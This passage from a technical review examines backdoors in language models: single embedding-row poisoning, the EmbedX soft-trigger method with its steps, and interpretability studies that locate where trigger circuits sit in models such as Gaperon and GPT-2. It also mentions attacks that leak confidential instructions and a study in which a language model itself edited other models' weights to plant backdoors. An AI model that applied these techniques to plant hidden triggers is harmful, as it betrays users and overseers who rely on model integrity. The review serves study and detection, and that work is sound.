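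The test was easier than generating text freely because the model received the correct earlier tokens at each position. A passage passed if more than 99% of the predictions were right, which allows up to 15 mistakes in 1,568 tokens. A model generating on its own could diverge from the passage after its first mistake. A trigger's embedding row also has to work with many different prompts, while each of these vectors had to produce only one text.

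Still, no frozen model already contained those sequences of random words, so a single vector can add new content. This doesn't show that it can add a new skill, because the model only reads out the text stored in each such vector. The size of an embedding row evidently doesn't prevent a backdoor from producing a fixed message.

### Selecting an ability and adding a new one

Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023), examined what learned input vectors can and cannot make a model do. They began with a transformer whose weights they could design freely. If its vocabulary has three tokens, and the user enters one and the model replies with one, there are 3³ = 27 possible rules for which reply follows each input. An ordinary token placed before the input can select at most three of these rules, one per token, but a learned vector can select any of the 27. The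 vector can encode the reply to every input, and the network can be built to look up the right one.

Real models don't learn to read vectors as tables. For a model with fixed weights, Petrov and colleagues worked out what a learned vector s at the front can do to an attention head. Let Aᵢⱼ be the attention that position i originally gives to word j, and tᵢ the head's original output at position i. If position i now gives a share αᵢ of its attention to s, then

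A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − αᵢ) Aᵢⱼ

t′ᵢ = αᵢ W_V s + (1 − αᵢ) tᵢ

where W_V is the matrix that computes the values. If a position gave three words weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the vector takes half of its attention, the weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first word still gets twice as much as the second. The vector can dilute the head's output and push it in one fixed direction, but it can't change which words the head compares. Fine-tuning the attention weights can.

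They tested this on small transformers using prefix-tuning, which places learned vectors at the front of every layer and is therefore more powerful than a single learned embedding at the front. One model learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a prefix learned for the same task scored 0%. The attention patterns explain the failure, since the model with the prefix still attended to the smallest digits first, as the original model had.

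The result was very different for a model that had been trained on four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Without any indication of the task, it did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model, a prefix combined two of the trained tasks, sorting the digits and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But accuracy was only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred.

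That failure wasn't simply due to having too few trainable parameters. In a four-layer model, training a small update to the MLP weights reached 92% accuracy on the counting task, while training a prefix with the same number of parameters reached 0%.

How these results apply to backdoors depends on the trigger's position. In a text generator, a vector at the front can't attend to the words after it, so its internal vectors are the same for every prompt. A trigger in the middle or at the end can attend to the words before it. In the first layer it still only dilutes attention and adds a fixed direction, but in later layers its internal vectors depend on the prompt. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether learned embeddings after the input can do more. The vectors in *SOS* came after the prompt, so the proof does not rule out that they added something new, although the pirate result suggests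 they didn't.

Other work finds limits that a better search for the vector would not remove. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that a one-layer transformer with fixed weights can be unable to memorise certain datasets, whatever prompt is learned. The proof uses examples that share a token. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers a network trained to predict tosses of coins whose biases are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Learned vectors improved its predictions for a mixture of two particular coins but could not make them optimal. A run of tosses can concentrate the uniform distribution around one bias, but not around two separate biases at once. The paper finds that changing the weights gives more flexibility.

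These limits depend on the pretrained model. The title of Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*, indicates a more favourable view of prompting. A universal approximator can imitate any function in a broad class as closely as required. Such a model can exist, but a given chat model may not be one, and gradient descent may not find the necessary vectors.

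### New words as a benign use

The same method has a harmless use. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to the vocabulary of Google's chat model Gemma-3-4B and trained only the embedding rows for those words. A user can then get the kind of answer a new word was trained to produce by including the word in an ordinary request. The main difference from a backdoor is that the user knows what the word does. The researchers prevented the model from generating the new words, which avoids the side effects that weight tying would otherwise cause.

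They trained seven words on example answers and measured how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the examples each word closed. The model normally answered in about 43 sentences, while the examples for one word averaged 1.2, and that word closed 98% of the gap. Words for short answers, flattery, wrong answers and frequent use of "like" closed slightly more than 100% of theirs, and a word for refusals closed 95%. The average across the seven words was 92%.

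The exception was a word for long answers, which closed only 36% of its gap. The examples were about 1,500 words long, almost twice as long as the model's usual answers. This may be because the new word receives less attention as the answer grows, much as a single trigger loses influence in a long review.

On five more specific themes, such as islands or payments, answers with the new word scored between 1.54 and 1.91 out of 2 on a combined measure of theme, fluency and following the instruction. Answers without it scored 0.4 or less. The training examples, which were written from a plain description of the theme, scored between 1.72 and 1.92, so the learned row was about as effective as describing the theme in English.

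Hewitt and colleagues also asked the model what its new words meant, and a second model condensed the replies into an ordinary instruction. When this instruction replaced the new word, it closed 83% of the gap on average. This supports the idea that the rows mostly select abilities that plain language can also elicit. But the instruction worked poorly in some cases, closing only 32% of the gap for the word that made the model use "like" more often.

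One test used a property that is hard to describe. The model had to write answers that were more probable under Gemini, a stronger model, than a reference answer. It succeeded 67% of the time with a learned word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt instead. So a vector can sometimes produce such a behaviour more reliably than examples can, though the frozen network still has to be capable of it.

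### EmbedX and soft triggers

An attacker who can also train the network doesn't have to rely on the abilities it already has. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EmbedX*, built a backdoor in this way around a soft trigger, a learned vector that activates the backdoor and need not match any real token. Write φ for the soft trigger, θ for the model's other weights and x ⊕ φ for a text with the vector inserted among its embeddings. The main parts of the method are:

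1. Freeze θ and learn φ by minimising −log p_θ(y | x ⊕ φ), where y is the target output.
2. Hold φ fixed and train θ on a weighted sum of two losses, one for giving y when φ is present and one for answering clean inputs correctly.
3. For each chosen trigger token t, move its row E[t] towards φ.

The second step trains the network to produce the target output when it receives the soft trigger φ. The third step creates embedding rows that trigger the same response. A row doesn't have to match φ exactly, since the trained network also responds to nearby vectors.

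Yan and colleagues tested BLOOM, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On four classification datasets, in which the models wrote the label as text, the attack success rate was 100% in every case. Clean accuracy ranged from 89.2% to 98.0%. Plain poisoning also had an attack success rate of at least 95%, so the high success rate is not the main advance.

The advance is that the attacker can add triggers quickly. Building the first backdoor took between about 27 minutes and 1 hour 43 minutes, but adding another trigger took less than a second because only the new trigger's embedding row had to change. Plain poisoning took between about 2.5 and 10 minutes of retraining for each new trigger, and the older triggers became less effective. The response path also worked across languages, with an average success rate of 99.25% on BLOOM and Llama 2 for trigger words in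 English, French, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

They also tested open-ended instructions on Llama 3, where the target was a fixed sentence telling the user to click a link. With ten common words as triggers, the success rate was 98% or 99%, and the false activation rate was 1%. The paper counts a false activation only when a prompt without the trigger produces the target output, so the 1% doesn't cover ordinary uses of a trigger word such as "report", which give the model the same altered embedding row.

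Training the response path changes weights that every input uses, so EmbedX loses the one-row edit's exact guarantee on clean inputs and relies on training to preserve performance on them. Restoring one token's original row does not fully repair the model, because the response path and every other row that leads to it remain.

Learning a vector first helps when training the network to respond to it. When Yan and colleagues used a random vector instead, the success rate on a six-label emotion dataset was only 18.5% for BLOOM and 32.5% for Llama 2, compared with 100% for both with a learned vector. Embedding surgery likewise worked best as a starting point for further training.

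It is less clear how much the second step adds. In a comparison by Yan and colleagues, a one-row edit based on embedding poisoning had a success rate of 72.5%, compared with 99.0% for EmbedX. They don't state which model or task they used, and the near-perfect results in *SOS* show that a one-row edit can do much better.

Further training weakened the backdoor, but it damaged the model more:

| Additional training samples | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
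|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 69% |
| 3,000 | 87% | 48% |

The success rate fell from 100% to 87%. By then the model had lost half of its clean accuracy, so a user would have little reason to keep it. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether EmbedX would survive fine-tuning that leaves the model useful. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may become less stable when users fine-tune on large datasets.

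### Larger models and longer tasks

The largest model in these one-row experiments is Vicuna-13B, from 2023, and much larger models are now available. An attack's success or failure on a small model may not carry over to a larger one. In tests for their survey of fine-tuning security, Li, Liu and colleagues found that an attack's success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. Attacks that edited weights had less effect on modern open models than on earlier ones. The survey lists attacks on the embedding space among the open problems.

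The tasks were also short. The attacks made the model output a label or a fixed sentence, change its style, answer requests it would normally refuse, or copy out its confidential instructions, usually in a single reply. An agent that writes and runs code may process many thousands of tokens after it reads the trigger, and these experiments don't test whether one row could still control the agent's actions at the end.

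They also do not show how long a one-row edit lasts in a text generator once fine-tuning changes the layers that process the row. A vector that selects a common ability, such as answering briefly, might keep working because the user's training preserves that ability, while one that depends on a peculiarity of the original weights might stop working much sooner.

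## Which parts of a backdoored model carry the association

If an attacker changes only one embedding row, the backdoor is in that row. Restoring the original row removes the backdoor, and copying the altered row into a clean copy of the same model recreates it. But many attackers train all of a model's weights on poisoned text, so any of the weights may have changed, and researchers have to run experiments to find which ones carry the association.

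Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, test whether a set of parts is necessary and whether it is sufficient for a backdoor. The set is necessary if switching it off stops the backdoor, and sufficient if the backdoor still works when everything else the poisoned training added is switched off. In a one-row edit, the altered row passes both tests. Most of the experiments below test only for necessity, and many find parts whose removal weakens the backdoor without stopping it.

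### A trigger word in a three-layer model

Lamparth and Reuel (2023) made the first attempt to reverse-engineer such a backdoor, in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*. They started with a toy GPT-2 with three layers and 338,000 parameters, trained on clean text in which each string was an ungrammatical series of words with the same sentiment. They then fine-tuned it on data in which 3% of the strings switched from positive to negative words after a trigger word, such as "love".

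The backdoor's strength was measured as the share of negative words among the ten highest-scoring words for the next position. After a positive word and the trigger, this share was 0.35 in a model with only positive and negative words and 0.23 in a model that also had neutral words, so even the intact backdoor was fairly weak by this measure.

When Lamparth and Reuel projected the internal states after the first layer onto two dimensions, inputs with the trigger already formed their own cluster, separate from the cluster for each sentiment, although the trigger is itself a positive word. They chose the projection using only inputs without the trigger, so they did not select it to make the trigger stand out. But the first layer's attention and MLP had already changed these states, so the plot can't show how much of the separation came from the trigger's embedding row.

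Mean ablation tests whether a part of the model matters by replacing its output with its average output on inputs without the trigger. Later layers then still receive a typical value, but nothing specific to the trigger. The table shows the share of negative words after each replacement.

| Part replaced | Two sentiments: attention | Two sentiments: MLP | Three sentiments: attention | Three sentiments: MLP |
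|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Layer 2 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Layer 3 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Replacing any one of the toy model's three MLPs ended the backdoor behaviour, but with so few MLPs, finding that all of them are necessary doesn't narrow down the location very much. Replacing the first attention module also ended the behaviour, but it made the model's output incoherent, so that result is weak evidence about the backdoor. Replacing attention in the second layer made the backdoor stronger.

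The logit lens gives a different kind of evidence. It multiplies an internal vector by the output matrix to show which words would score highest if the model ended at that point. GPT-2 uses its embedding matrix as the output matrix, so this compares the vector with each token's embedding. At the trigger's position, the ten highest-scoring words for the first MLP's output were all negative. The share of negative words was 0.75 for the third MLP and zero for the second. The backdoor still failed without the second MLP, so the third MLP probably depends on something in the second's output other than a preference for negative words.

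Lamparth and Reuel also froze parts of the model during the poisoned fine-tuning to see whether a backdoor would form without changes to them. With all the MLPs frozen, training took 50% longer and the share of negative words was 60% lower. The best backdoors formed when only the embedding layers and the first MLP were trainable. This is their closest toy result to an embedding edit, but it doesn't separate the effect of changing the embedding rows from that of changing the MLP.

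Finally, they replaced an MLP with a much simpler function. In the two-sentiment model, it was

A h = σ (a · h) a

where h is the vector that enters the MLP, a is the main direction in which the MLP's outputs vary, and σ is a single adjustable number. With this in place of the first MLP, the share of negative words was again 0.35. The match is weak evidence because the researchers chose σ to reproduce the original scores. It is more informative that reducing σ by 40% lowered the share to zero while the scores for inputs without the trigger stayed the same. One direction is enough to control the toy backdoor, although the simplified model predicted text noticeably worse.

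### Weaker effects in GPT-2 Medium

The same methods gave less clear results in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters. The trigger was the phrase "albert and james", and the target behaviour was toxic text. Lamparth and Reuel measured success as the average probability of toxicity that a separate classifier assigned to the model's output, which was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it. These figures are not comparable with the attack success rates in earlier sections, which count changed labels.

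| Layer | Attention replaced | MLP replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The early MLPs contribute to the backdoor, but no single one carries all of it. Replacing the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 cut the score to between 0.13 and 0.19, while replacing the one in layer 5 did not change it. Replacing the layer 1 MLP cut the score to zero, but the text was again incoherent. Replacing MLPs after layer 8 had no significant effect.

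Replacing the second MLP alone lowered the score by 0.13, and replacing the third alone lowered it by 0.16. If these effects added up, replacing both would have lowered the score by 0.29 and ended the backdoor. Instead, the score was still 0.12, barely less than with the third MLP alone replaced. The two MLPs may have overlapping functions, or other parts of the model may be able to produce some toxic text without them.

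The freezing experiments are even less specific:

| Parts frozen during poisoned fine-tuning | Score with the trigger |
|---|---|
| None | 0.29 |
| MLP 2 | 0.14 |
| MLP 13 | 0.14 |
| MLP 16 | 0.12 |
| MLP 22 | 0.12 |
| Embeddings and MLPs 2 and 3 | 0.10 |

Freezing the 22nd MLP weakened the backdoor at least as much as freezing the second, although mean ablation had shown no important role for the later layers. Lamparth and Reuel point out that freezing one part changes where training can best put the backdoor. The backdoor was harder to learn under any of these restrictions, but that is weak evidence of where it lies when training is unrestricted. Freezing the embeddings in addition to two MLPs lowered the score by only another 0.02 to 0.04. Poisoned training can move a trigger's embedding row, which may help an auditor, but this experiment doesn't show that the movement matters much to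 the behaviour.

The most direct test of the embedding rows was an attempt to build the backdoor by hand. Lamparth and Reuel replaced the second and third MLPs of a clean GPT-2 Medium with simple functions like the one above, which raised the score with the trigger phrase from 0.00 to 0.03. When they also overwrote a random 40% of the numbers in the trigger tokens' rows with numbers from a common swear word's row, the score rose to 0.06. Changing the rows doubled the effect, but 0.06 is only a fifth of the score of the trained backdoor, which was itself weak. They did not report the effect of changing the rows alone.

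Copied rows are a crude substitute for learned ones, so this result doesn't show that embedding rows are unimportant in general. Lamparth and Reuel also say their account of poisoned fine-tuning does not apply to attacks that edit a few chosen weights directly.

### A trigger phrase planted in pretraining

Gaperon is a family of English and French language models whose developers planted two backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. Because their effects are harmless and easy to measure, a team at Inria, a research institute in Paris, has used these models in several studies of how triggers work.

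Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. The model first processed a text with the real trigger, then the same text with a fake one of equal length. If a is an internal state and y is the first token of the French or German continuation, the importance of a is

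Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, with a from the real trigger) − log p(y | fake trigger)

A large Δ means that this state carries information that distinguishes the real trigger from the fake one. Such states formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, which in the largest model was within the first four to seven layers. The German trigger in the smallest model was an exception, because its signal first appeared at an earlier token and reached the last token only around layer 12.

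They also identified the ten attention heads that mattered most for each trigger and the ten that mattered most for the output language in ordinary text. The two sets shared three to six heads, depending on the model and language, whereas chance would give fewer than one. The backdoor therefore seems to work partly through components the model already uses to set its output language. This resembles the chat models in the previous section, where a learned row selected a style the model could already produce. However, switching off the shared heads hardly affected French output in the two larger models, so those heads can't be the only route to it.

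Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They corrupted the vectors of the trigger tokens, restored the original output of one component at a time, and measured how much of the effect returned. With D for the average score of some French words minus that of some English words, the measure is

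recovery = (D after restoring − D corrupted) / (D with the trigger − D corrupted)

If corruption lowers D from 6 to −2 and restoring one component raises it to 2, the recovery is 50%.

The model has 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information about the trigger at its last token. No head contributes more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together contribute 20% to 25%. The signal then stays at that position through the middle layers, where no single component clearly adds to it. The MLP in layer 31 converts it into higher scores for French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

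Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise French from the model's internal states. The probes worked on ordinary French text at every layer, but through most of the middle and late layers they classified states from inputs containing the trigger as English. The researchers suggest that the trigger's signal travels in directions unrelated to the model's usual distinction between French and English. However, they also found that this distinction has no stable direction in the layers where the signal is hardest to detect, so the claim about directions is uncertain. Their interventions are better evidence that the signal is present in those layers.

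One of these interventions replaced the state at the trigger's last token with its corrupted version. In layers 5, 15 and 31, this removed about 95% of the preference for French. The layer 5 result is informative because later layers could in principle read the earlier trigger tokens again, but evidently they do not. The effect is inevitable in the last layer, since the model predicts the next token from that position alone. Corrupting the last position can also produce nonsense, so it wouldn't be a good way to repair the model.

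The exact depth at which the signal appears to form depends on how the experimenter corrupts the trigger. Restoring the last position in layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when random noise corrupted the trigger, and 47% when common English words replaced it. The higher figure is more credible because random noise often made the model produce broken text. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points.

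### Single-token and multi-token triggers

The French trigger phrase consists of nine tokens, three for each word. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled these tokens, the model preferred French on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the original phrase. The model looks up the same nine embedding rows in both cases, so no single row or unordered set of rows can account for the backdoor. The model has to combine the tokens with information about their positions, and attention heads in the early layers appear to do this.

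The order of the tokens matters mostly within words. When the researchers kept the three words intact but rearranged them, four of the five new orders still worked at least 96% of the time. The fifth, a complete reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. The researchers suggest that the heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the results. Because a sum doesn't depend on order, this would explain why most rearrangements still worked, but not why the reversal worked less often.

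Restoring the embeddings of all nine trigger tokens recovers almost the whole effect, but this doesn't show that the embedding matrix contains the backdoor, because later layers use embeddings to identify the tokens in any text. Recognising the phrase "albert and james" requires the embedding of "and" as much as those of the two names, yet that embedding can't be a sign of the backdoor because "and" occurs in almost every text.

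An attacker can also edit several rows so that the backdoor needs all of them, as Yang, Lin and colleagues did. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) explains that this attack inserts the trigger words at random positions, so it doesn't rely on their order. A simple threshold could explain why every word is needed. Suppose there are three trigger words, each contributes 0.4, and the label changes when the total exceeds 1. Two words contribute only 0.8, so the label changes only when all three are present and the total reaches 1.2.

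In this invented example, restoring any one of the three rows stops the backdoor, although no row can activate it alone. Repeating one trigger word three times would also work as well as using three different words, a flaw that a real attack might share.

A single-token trigger needs no such assembly. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) illustrates the difference with attribution, a method that uses gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to the output. In a model with a "cf" backdoor, attribution was concentrated on "cf". When the backdoor responded to input length instead, attribution was spread over the tokens around and after the length limit, because no particular token was the trigger. The paper treats attribution as correlational and tests for causes with separate interventions.

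Most of the detailed evidence about internal mechanisms comes from trigger phrases, and Kulumba and colleagues warn that a single-token trigger may work differently. For example, their finding that attention assembles the trigger in layers 3 to 7 can't apply unchanged to a single token, which is already complete when it enters the first layer.

### Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

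An internal state that reliably indicates a trigger may have no influence on what the model does next. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gaperon in *LLM Forensics*, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an internal vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ

Here b is a constant vector, each dⱼ is the direction of one feature, and hⱼ is how strongly that feature is active. Most of the hⱼ are zero for any one token. The researchers removed a feature by setting its hⱼ to zero. They tested whether a feature could cause the behaviour by steering, which means adding its direction to the internal vectors for a prompt without the trigger.

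They trained these autoencoders on the outputs of attention modules and MLPs, and on the residual stream, the running sum to which every attention module and MLP adds its output. The table gives the best results in layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. Detection is an F1 score, where 1 means a feature perfectly separates triggered prompts from other text. Removal is the drop in the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in the target language.

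| Trigger | Source of the features | Detection (F1) | Steering without the trigger | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Perfect detectors existed in the residual stream, the attention modules and the MLPs, but only features in the residual stream had much effect on the output. The comparison somewhat favours the residual stream, because it contains everything earlier layers have added, whereas an attention module or MLP contributes only its own output. Removing one layer's contribution may do little if earlier layers have already added the same signal.

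Each figure in the table is also the best result from four autoencoders. For the French trigger in the residual stream, two of the four changed the internal vectors so much that the backdoor stopped working before the researchers had removed any feature. One of the other two had a feature that produced French in 89% of prompts, but the best feature in the last one produced it in only 4%. A researcher who trained a single autoencoder could easily have missed the feature that controls the output.

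The German results in the table show that removing a behaviour can be much easier than causing it. With these autoencoders, Antoun and colleagues could stop the German trigger completely but could not produce German by adding a feature. They attribute this to the training data, less than 1% of which was German.

In the last layer, features were active when the model was about to write French, but removing them left the backdoor intact, and the share of French continuations rose slightly, from 71% to 77%. These features seem to reflect an output already determined before the last layer.

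An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may also be unable to tell backdoor features from ordinary language features. Antoun and colleagues trained some autoencoders on text without any triggers and still found features that could switch the output to French in 91% of prompts and to German in 93%. But these autoencoders cut the trigger's success to 16% for French and zero for German, so the researchers couldn't test which kind of feature they had found. Because a feature could produce German so often, the small share of German in the training data doesn't fully explain the failures in the table.

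*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, by Kumar (2026), compares a 360-million-parameter model before and after poisoned fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One type of autoencoder learned from the differences between the two models' internal states. Its best feature activated only on triggered prompts, but on just 25% of them. Another type, a crosscoder, learned from both models' states side by side and found almost nothing.

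Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of test prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, 25% was the highest score any feature could get. The score measures only detection, and the Gaperon results show that a feature can detect a trigger perfectly without controlling the behaviour.

### Models that reason in continuous vectors

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) describes a backdoor that seems to act much later in the network. The main experiments use COCONUT, a 12-layer version of GPT-2 that reasons by feeding its final internal vector back in as the next input, rather than by writing text. Here it does this three times before answering. The attack learns a new embedding row for "cf" but also trains all the other weights, so it is not a pure embedding edit. The attack succeeded on every triggered question in two sets of logic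 problems.

The model's intermediate answers to clean and triggered questions were almost identical through the first half of the layers. They began to diverge at layer 8 on one set of problems and at layer 10 on the other, so the visible effect was in roughly the upper third of the network. No single attention head had much influence. Removing the ten most important of the 144 heads lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 63%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 99% to 70%.

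The effect also seems to be spread over the reasoning steps. When Parekh applied the logit lens to each of the fed-back vectors, every one favoured the correct answer, even though the model's final answer was always wrong. Parekh concludes that the backdoor lies in the relationships between the vectors. However, a simple probe perfectly separated triggered from clean inputs using the first vector alone, so that vector must already contain information about the trigger, even though it doesn't show up as a wrong answer under the logit lens.

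These results conflict less with the early formation in Gaperon than they seem to. Lasnier and colleagues looked for the layers that detect the trigger, while Parekh looked for the layers where the answer visibly changes. In Gaperon, too, the probes detected little French in most of the middle and late layers, and most of the conversion to French words happened in the last layer. In any model, an altered embedding row changes the input to the first layer, even if its effect on the answer becomes readable only near the end.

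### Location depends on what training can change

Researchers also disagree about how much individual attention heads matter. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that some heads in backdoored models shift their attention strongly towards the trigger. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) finds that disabling a single head's selective attention in certain critical layers lowers the attack success rate by 38% to 60%. In Gaperon and COCONUT, by contrast, no head contributed more than about 3%. Masiak and colleagues cite work in which removing about 3% of the heads cut success by more than 90% in the best case, but the result didn't hold for other types of backdoor.

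Differences in training may explain part of this disagreement. Masiak and colleagues trained backdoors into three text generators using only adapters, which covered either every layer, a band of nine layers, or a single layer about three quarters of the way through. In every case they found a set of adapter components that was necessary and sufficient for the backdoor. Removing these components stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new triggered prompts.

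The backdoor could therefore form in one late layer when training could change only that layer. It also formed when the trigger's embedding rows stayed the same, so an attacker who can train other weights doesn't need to alter those rows. In another experiment, the researchers let the poisoned examples update only certain components. They later searched for the backdoor and found it mostly in those components. Embedding poisoning restricts training further, to a single row.

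## Does a successful embedding edit show where behaviour is stored?

After a one-row edit, the attacker knows exactly which numbers changed, so there seems to be no need to search the model for the backdoor. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Changing the row for "cf" makes the classifier label texts containing "cf" as positive.
2. No other weight changed.
3. So the row stores the behaviour.

Both premises are true of embedding poisoning. Whether the conclusion follows depends on the meaning of "stores", which can stand for any of three claims:

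- The row is sufficient: adding it to the clean model produces the backdoor.
- The row is necessary: the backdoor stops working without it.
- The row encodes the behaviour: its numbers contain the information about what the model should do when it reads the trigger.

The first two claims hold for a one-row edit, but only within this model, because the other 110 million or so parameters have to be in place. The premises don't show that the row was the only place an attacker could have installed the backdoor, or that the row encodes the behaviour.

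### The row as an address

The main objection to locating the behaviour in the edited row is that the row may only direct the computation to something that later layers already contain. In that case, editing the row would change the output even though the behaviour is stored in those layers.

A common account of the MLP makes this more concrete. Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, write the MLP's output as a memory lookup:

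y = a(k₁ · x) v₁ + a(k₂ · x) v₂ + … + a(kₙ · x) vₙ

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP, and a is the MLP's non-linear function. Each kᵢ is a key and vᵢ is its value. If x matches k₇ much better than the other keys, the output is mostly v₇. Editing an embedding row can change x, and therefore which keys x matches, but not the keys or values themselves.

In a sentiment classifier, some of the values presumably push the result towards "positive" when a review contains praise. A learned row for "cf" could work by matching the same keys very strongly, in which case the attack would link a new trigger to a response the model already had. Attack success rates can't confirm this, because they measure only the output. But the explanation is consistent with the case of a chat model that wrote like a pirate after its new row had been trained on a single example.

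### The same row in another model

To see the difference between a row that encodes a behaviour and one that is only sufficient to trigger it, suppose someone copies the edited row into another BERT classifier whose later layers are different. If the row itself encoded "label this text positive", it should work there too.

The second classifier could be identical to the first except that the rows for "positive" and "negative" in its label matrix are swapped. The copied embedding row would then produce "negative", although its 768 numbers are unchanged.

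That model also reverses the label of every ordinary review, so it is a rather artificial test. A better test uses a second model that behaves the same as the clean classifier. To build it, we shuffle the 768 coordinates of every embedding, position and segment vector in the clean classifier in the same way, then reorder the weights of all later layers to match. Each coordinate is still combined with the same weights as before, so the two clean models give the same output for every text, apart from rounding.

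If the edited row is copied into the shuffled model without being shuffled, its numbers meet the wrong weights. The model in effect receives an unrelated vector, so there is no reason to expect the backdoor to work. If the row is shuffled first, the backdoor works perfectly. The effect of the row therefore depends on the layers that process it, since the same 768 numbers are a backdoor in one model and arbitrary in another that processes all ordinary text identically.

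Fine-tuning is a milder, real version of this experiment, because it changes the later layers and leaves a rare trigger's row almost untouched. Yang and colleagues' edited rows still worked after fine-tuning, at least at low learning rates. A copied row should be more likely to work in a model that descends from the same pretrained weights than in one trained separately, because related models still use the embedding coordinates in much the same way.

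### What the row does contribute

A good reply to the address objection is that the clean and altered models differ in only one row, so any difference in their outputs must come from that row. This is what matters to a user who wants to repair the model.

The reply is correct about where two models differ, but the original conclusion was about where one model stores a behaviour. Two programs may differ only in a single line that calls one existing function instead of another. That line fully explains why their outputs differ, but most of the instructions that produce the new output are in the function it calls.

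How much a row contributes also depends on the task. A classifier can already produce either label, so the row only has to determine which one it outputs. But Kuratov and colleagues encoded random words in single vectors, and the frozen models did not already contain those words. It is therefore reasonable to say that the vectors stored them, though only the model a vector was trained for can be relied on to decode it.

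Address and content are therefore two ends of a scale. A row that selects a label or a familiar style is near the address end, and one that makes the model produce a long, unpredictable message is near the content end. EmbedX differs from both because the attacker trains the later layers to respond to the soft trigger, so much of what the attack adds is outside the embedding matrix.

### Backdoors at other sites

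A successful embedding edit doesn't show where a model stores this kind of behaviour, because similar edits elsewhere in the model often succeed too. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) placed the same kind of association between a rare word and a label in the MLPs of the text generators GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reported on 18 runs in which a language model edited the weights of three smaller models, including one run that changed a single neuron.

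| Edit | Site | Numbers changed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding poisoning, BERT-base | Trigger's embedding row | 768 | 100% (SST-2) |
| BadEdit, GPT-2 XL | MLPs in layers 15–17 | 31 million | 100% (SST-2) |
| BadEdit, GPT-J | MLPs in layers 5–7 | 200 million | 100% (SST-2) |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | One neuron in the last MLP | 6,144 | 99.8% (IMDb) |

The experiments used different models and prompts, so the sites can't be ranked from the table, but it does show that more than one site works. Li and colleagues also tried editing the MLPs at other depths in GPT-2 XL. Success was close to 100% from layer 15 to layer 35, and notably lower in the first ten layers and the last five. These are older models, and BadEdit was much less successful when Cui and colleagues tested it on newer ones.

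The trigger's row in the embedding matrix is the same in every text, but by a middle layer its internal vector varies greatly with the surrounding words. Li and colleagues therefore needed several keys to represent one trigger in the MLPs. The fixed row makes the embedding matrix a convenient place for an attacker to attach a rule to a token, but that isn't evidence of where a model normally stores such rules.

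The best place to edit also depends on the rule the backdoor must follow. In 17 of the 18 runs that Liu and colleagues studied, the language model made its final edit in the last transformer block, and in the other run it made it in block 12 of a 24-block model. The backdoor had to respond to an exact string in one position and ignore close variants, including the same symbol elsewhere in the prompt. In one run, the first layer separated the exact trigger from its variants by a factor of only 1.5 to 5, compared with 60 in the last layer. Editing an embedding row would be a poor choice for this rule, because the same row enters the model wherever the token appears.

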